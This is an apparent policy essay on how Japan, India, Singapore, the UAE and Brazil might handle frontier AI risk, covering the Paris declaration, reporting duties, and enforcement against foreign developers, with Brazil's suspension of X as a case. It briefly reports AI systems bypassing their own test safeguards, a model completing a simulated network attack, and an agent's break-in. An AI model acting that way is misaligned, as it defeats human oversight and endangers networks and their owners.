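Britain could do more. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. British officials learned more from that test than they could have from a press release. The institute had no legal power to demand access to the model, but it had a few hundred staff, a record of earlier tests and a working relationship with Anthropic.

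The episode partly supports self-regulation, since Anthropic held back a product it could have sold. But Anthropic did so under its own policy, and none of the five governments could have required it. Anthropic also decided which organisations would get the model first. A bank in Osaka or Mumbai that was not on the list had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software it used. This gave governments a concrete reason to want some say in such decisions, even where they did not want to regulate AI in general.

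Mythos's effect on policy is harder to establish. Japan's working group first met more than six months after the announcement, and its members discussed the misuse of highly capable models at length. In India, Vaishnaw began talking about a new law two months after the announcement, but neither he nor Krishnan is known to have named Mythos as the reason.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

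In September, other governments went beyond defence when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The opening of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) explains that they were reacting partly to capable AI systems that had bypassed the safeguards of their own tests.

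On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting on AI security. The closing declaration has three main commitments. The signatories will work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They accept that everyone in the industry is accountable according to their role. They will also share information about serious incidents, and governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

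Developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms for the models they control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. This goes beyond Brazil's bill, which mostly does not cover models before they reach the market. Developers also agreed to support outside evaluation, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The declaration therefore touches on all six questions in the table, but it is soft law and leaves the hardest points to the signatories. Companies and governments committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means very little in a country whose authorities have set none. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories did not agree on a shared limit to acceptable risk.

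Accounts differ on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Two days after the meeting, Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed. But the Dutch government's list of 10 November, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone.

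The Dutch list is probably right. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, and the wording was changing too. The version the Élysée posted that evening, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to the signatories' list of urgent results. Most likely Japan joined after the first list went out, and some reports relied on that list. The Tokyo company Sakana AI appears on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

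Signing would also fit what Takaichi told the meeting. She called cyberattacks and loss of control new security challenges and repeated that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Two days later, her officials presented their first draft of binding duties.

India, Singapore, the UAE and Brazil are on neither list. Their absence doesn't prove that they objected, since none of them is known to have explained it and France may not have asked them all to sign. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

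### The case for leaving frontier risk out

A government might have good reasons to leave frontier risk to others. None of the five countries has a developer at the frontier. The companies that build frontier models already face binding rules in California and the EU, and they sell much the same models everywhere, so a test that European law requires also protects people in Brazil and India. A second set of tests would take up the time of experts whom a smaller country needs for other work.

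Fake videos, fraud and biased software are already hurting people, while an AI-assisted epidemic has not happened. Indian officials have few specialists and must decide what to do first. Their committee conceded that officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" even to judge the AI systems they buy.

Misuse crosses borders. Someone in one country can use a chatbot from a second to attack a hospital in a third, and the hospital's government has the most to lose and the least information. Under California's law, developers report critical incidents to a state office in California, but India's CERT-In and Singapore's cybersecurity agency have no right to see those reports. Similarly, OpenAI did not tell Australia about its agent's break-in until weeks after discovering it.

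Foreign tests may not protect everyone equally. If testers mostly try dangerous requests in English, a model could pass in California and still be easier to misuse in Telugu. The joint test of 2025 found only modest gaps between languages on ordinary harmful requests, and it is unclear how large the gaps would be for weapons or cyberattacks.

The lack of a frontier developer at home is also a weaker reason to leave out frontier risk than it sounds, because other developers later reach the same dangerous abilities. A company that trails the leaders by eighteen months will have a model with roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview in late 2027. That model will no longer be at the frontier, but it will find the same flaws in any software that hasn't been fixed. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute lets anyone download most of its Falcon models, and India is subsidising 20 foundation model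 projects. Developers in either country could reach that level while their government still regarded frontier risk as a foreign problem.

The shortage of staff is a convincing reason not to set up a state testing regime, but a much weaker reason not to impose a duty to report. A handful of officials could read incident reports from five or ten developers, and they would need far less expertise than someone judging whether a model can help make a weapon. A government could begin with the reports and build a testing team later, using what it learned. Japan's drafters roughly followed this order, with duties to report and answer questions now and a larger role for the safety institute as it grows. Singapore already has capable testers and could do the same more quickly, which makes its lack of a reporting duty harder to explain than India's.

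## Can these governments bind developers based abroad?

A reporting duty helps only if companies obey it, and the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Sceptics conclude that binding law would be pointless in a country with no frontier developer of its own. They argue that a foreign developer is outside the country's jurisdiction, that the market is too small to matter to it, and that it can withdraw if it dislikes the rules. The government would then either be unable to enforce its law or drive the developer out and deprive local people of a useful service.

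### Is the developer out of reach?

Governments often write rules that apply to foreign companies. India's and Brazil's data protection laws cover foreign firms that offer services to people in those countries, and Japan's draft amendment would cover foreign AI services with enough use in Japan. Enforcing such rules is harder, because Japanese officials can't search an office in San Francisco and American courts normally refuse to collect another government's fines. To enforce its rules, a government therefore needs something inside its own borders to act on.

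A government can require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, who receives orders and answers for the company. Since 2021 India has made large social networks employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution. Governments can abuse this power. That year India threatened to arrest Twitter employees over posts about farmers' protests, NPR (2024) reported. Japan has been gentler. Its Companies Act requires foreign firms that do continuous business there to register a representative, and in 2022 ministries asked 48 technology companies to comply. Google and Meta were among those that registered.

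A government can also put pressure on a developer's customers. It can write safety tests into its own contracts, which requires no legal power over the developer, and its regulators can set conditions for the firms they license. In October 2026 India's telecoms regulator proposed that operators report serious AI incidents and adopt board-approved AI policies, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). An operator running its network with a model from Orrin, the invented chatbot developer, would have to ask Orrin what had gone wrong in an incident.

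Data localisation rules make companies keep certain data in the country. India's central bank has required this for payment data since 2018. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reports that Indian customers of Anthropic's Claude could choose to keep their data in India from August 2026, amid growing demand for local access. India's IT ministry has also considered making companies store AI models locally. Local servers give a court something to seize or inspect. But a server that answers customers' questions holds little evidence of how the developer trained or tested the model, and each extra copy of a model gives thieves another chance to steal it.

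Governments control the land, electricity and tax breaks that data centres need, so they could ask for incident reports or test access in return. Singapore, which rations data centres, and the UAE, whose data-centre campus will host OpenAI, are well placed to do this. However, the UAE's campus needs American chips, which come with conditions set by the US government, and a developer can usually train its models elsewhere.

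### How Brazil made X comply

Brazil used several of these measures at once against the social network X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered X to block accounts under investigation for threats and anti-democratic posts, and its owner, Elon Musk, refused. On 17 August, after Moraes threatened to arrest its representative, X closed its Brazilian office but kept the service running. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. X did not, and on 30 August he suspended it throughout Brazil.

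In the order, Moraes (2024) cited the Civil Code, which requires foreign companies authorised to operate in Brazil to have a representative who can receive court papers. He also cited Article 12 of the 2014 internet law, which lets courts suspend an online provider's activities. He told the telecoms regulator to carry out the block, and set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), software that can hide a user's location. He also told Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps from their stores, but put that part on hold the same day. A panel of five judges confirmed the suspension on 2 September.

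To collect the fines, Moraes treated X and Starlink, the satellite internet company Musk also controls, as one economic group and froze Starlink's accounts. On 11 September he ordered R$18.35 million transferred from the two companies to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). A week later X changed network providers and became reachable again, which it called inadvertent. A Gazeta do Acre (2024) reported a further fine of R$10 million for the two days X was reachable, and one of R$300,000 for leaving the company without a representative. The fines totalled R$28.6 million, about $5.2 million.

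X then named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid, although it first sent the money to the wrong bank account, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

The fines were tiny for Musk, so the loss of the market probably mattered more. X had 24.3 million Brazilian users in 2023, and an analyst at the research firm Emarketer told NPR that Brazil was its third-largest market. In a similar dispute in 2022, the messaging app Telegram returned after agreeing to name a representative, according to Congresso em Foco.

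Meyer and Bustamante (2024), in *Musk’s X Banned in Brazil*, agreed that billionaires should obey local law but objected that one judge held too much power and that the VPN fine came without due process. According to Reason Foundation's *How Brazil’s X ban signals growing control over online free speech*, legal scholars dispute that the Civil Code requires every foreign company to have a representative. A statute that clearly required AI developers to have one would avoid that dispute.

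The U.S. House Judiciary Committee also complained in a report that Brazilian officials order platforms to remove posts worldwide. An order to retrain Orrin's model would raise a similar problem because Orrin sells the same model everywhere, but an order to filter what the chatbot tells Brazilian users would not.

### Why blocking an AI model is different

A government could block Orrin's website much as Brazil blocked X. The public might mind this less than a block on X, because people can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes but lose their followers when they leave X.

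Business customers are harder to cut off. Many reach a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, so blocking Orrin's own site wouldn't cut them off. Blocking the cloud provider would shut down unrelated systems across the country. Even a precise block could disable software a hospital uses to sort its appointments, so ministers would hesitate to order one.

A block would do nothing about attackers abroad either, whereas much of the harm Moraes feared from X depended on Brazilians reading the posts.

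Blocking works worst against open-weight models. If Orrin had released one, it could name a representative, pay its fines and delete the file from its own site, but copies that other people had downloaded would still work. Even a large model's file fits on an external hard drive. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if a Chinese laboratory gives its model away and has no office in Brazil, it has no accounts there to freeze. According to 日本時事新聞, Google told the Japanese working group that safety standards should apply to companies of every nationality, including those that release open weights. That is fair, but even with such standards, governments could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

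The largest open models still need expensive servers, so most users rent access from a hosting company. If that company has a data centre in São Paulo or Mumbai, the Brazilian or Indian government can order it to drop a dangerous model or monitor its use. This would stop casual misuse but not a well-funded group that rents servers abroad. The sceptics are therefore largely right about open-weight models once the weights are public. A government has to influence the developer before release, when it usually has the least information.

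### Is the market too small, and would the developer leave?

The table applies the three premises to a developer that sells access to its model.

| Government | Can it reach a foreign developer? | Is the market too small to matter? | What would a developer lose by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, through registered representatives and licensed customers | No; it is large and wealthy | Contracts with banks and large companies |
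| India | Yes, if the developer has staff, servers or large customers there | No, though each user spends little | One of the largest groups of AI users in the world |
| Singapore | Yes; many foreign firms have regional offices there | Yes, by itself | A base for selling to Southeast Asia |
| UAE | Yes, though more as a host and investor than through law | Yes, by itself | Computing capacity and investment |
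| Brazil | Yes, as X found | No | The largest market in Latin America |

Japan has an advantage with American developers because they want to sell to its cautious, well-funded companies. Anthropic, for instance, is working with the electronics company NEC and eight financial institutions on AI for finance, according to Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*. Singapore has unusual reach over Chinese companies because TikTok and Alibaba's cloud business run international operations from there.

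A small market limits how much a government can demand. Suppose Orrin makes $60 million a year in profit in Japan and $4 million in Singapore. If each government required its own tests, costing $10 million a year, Orrin would comply in Japan and leave Singapore. If each asked only for a copy of the incident reports Orrin already writes for California, costing $200,000 a year, it would stay in both.

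Developers sometimes withdraw products. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil in July 2024 during its dispute with the data protection authority, and later restored them. Both companies could fix the problem cheaply. Meta held out longer against the EU. Its licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people and companies based there no right to use the versions that could read images. A threat to leave is therefore believable when a duty is expensive or vague, but much less so when a company only has to file a report.

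### Who can get the restricted models

These countries also depend on foreign developers. Banks and agencies in other countries had to ask Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April. By mid-May, Japan's three largest banks expected to get access as part of closer cooperation between Tokyo and Washington against cyberattacks, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *最新AI｢ミュトス｣のアクセス権､日本の3メガバンクが確保できる見通し* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a few Indian organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received the model in June.

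Access then turned out to depend on the US government as well. *US Govt Takes Control Over Claud Mythos* (Ghosh, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had suspended its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US directive restricted foreign nationals' access on national security grounds. Anthropic argued that the evidence did not justify such a broad step, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 ban explained* (2026).

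Late that month, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (IANS, *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026), and a global rollout began on 1 July. In the meantime, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security had launched models that they presented as alternatives (Constantin, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, 2026).

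The Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had Mythos by early November, seven months after Anthropic announced the Preview. IT ministry officials said the agency would test the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". No government body or bank in Singapore, the UAE or Brazil is known to have announced access to Mythos, although some may have it without saying so.

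None of the five governments had binding safety duties for frontier developers in June, and their light rules did not protect them from the directive, which Washington issued for its own security reasons. A finance minister might still reasonably worry about annoying a company whose model protects the country's banks, since a developer can quietly make a difficult country wait longer for access. But Anthropic supports binding rules for frontier developers in Japan, so it would be odd for it to punish Japan for adopting them.

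### Could middle powers act together?

Together, the five governments could ask for more than any one of them could alone. They have about 1.8 billion people between them, and a developer that could satisfy all five with one set of tests would have less reason to leave Singapore. So far their joint statements have been general. In September 2026 India, Brazil, the EU, Canada and Australia issued a declaration supporting closer cooperation on AI, climate finance, global health and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins EU, Brazil, Canada and Australia to back multilateralism* (2026).

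India's aims are in tension. While other leaders at the United Nations called for oversight of frontier models, foreign minister S. Jaishankar asked for a larger role for the Global South, as Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reported. Days later he defended each country's freedom to develop models that suit its national priorities, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). A government that insists on this freedom may later resist limits on its own developers.

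The BRICS group, which includes India, Brazil, the UAE and China, also discussed AI in New Delhi that month. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) criticised the group's declaration for promising safety without restraining frontier development. Mithun MK proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators access to their training systems, and that governments agree on capability thresholds that trigger more tests or a temporary halt, but also warned that a pause could protect the lead of American and Chinese firms.

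At the same summit, China proposed cooperation on open-source AI. Chinese analysts told the state newspaper Global Times that the cooperation would need more political trust between China and India (Deng, 2026, *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*). The plan would give poorer countries cheap access to AI, but it would also spread the models that governments find hardest to control after release.

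On 23 October IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, EconoTimes reported. If the countries with the strongest developers tested models the same way, others could rely on the results. But a group that small has to include the United States and China, so it would not be an alliance of middle powers. It would also exclude most of the Global South, although Jaishankar had just asked for it to have a larger role. The United States had rejected global governance of AI in February, and even if it joined, the shared principles would be soft law.

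The five governments would also struggle to form a bloc of their own. The UAE's investment company MGX owns part of OpenAI, and any member could attract data centres by offering looser terms than the rest. American trade retaliation would probably fall on whichever government enforced the rules first.

A narrower agreement on incident reports would avoid most of these problems. If Japan passes its amendment, it will receive foreign developers' reports of serious harm, and it could share relevant warnings with India, Singapore or Brazil before those countries have laws of their own. Japan's drafters have promised to protect trade secrets, so the bill would need to say what officials may share and with whom.
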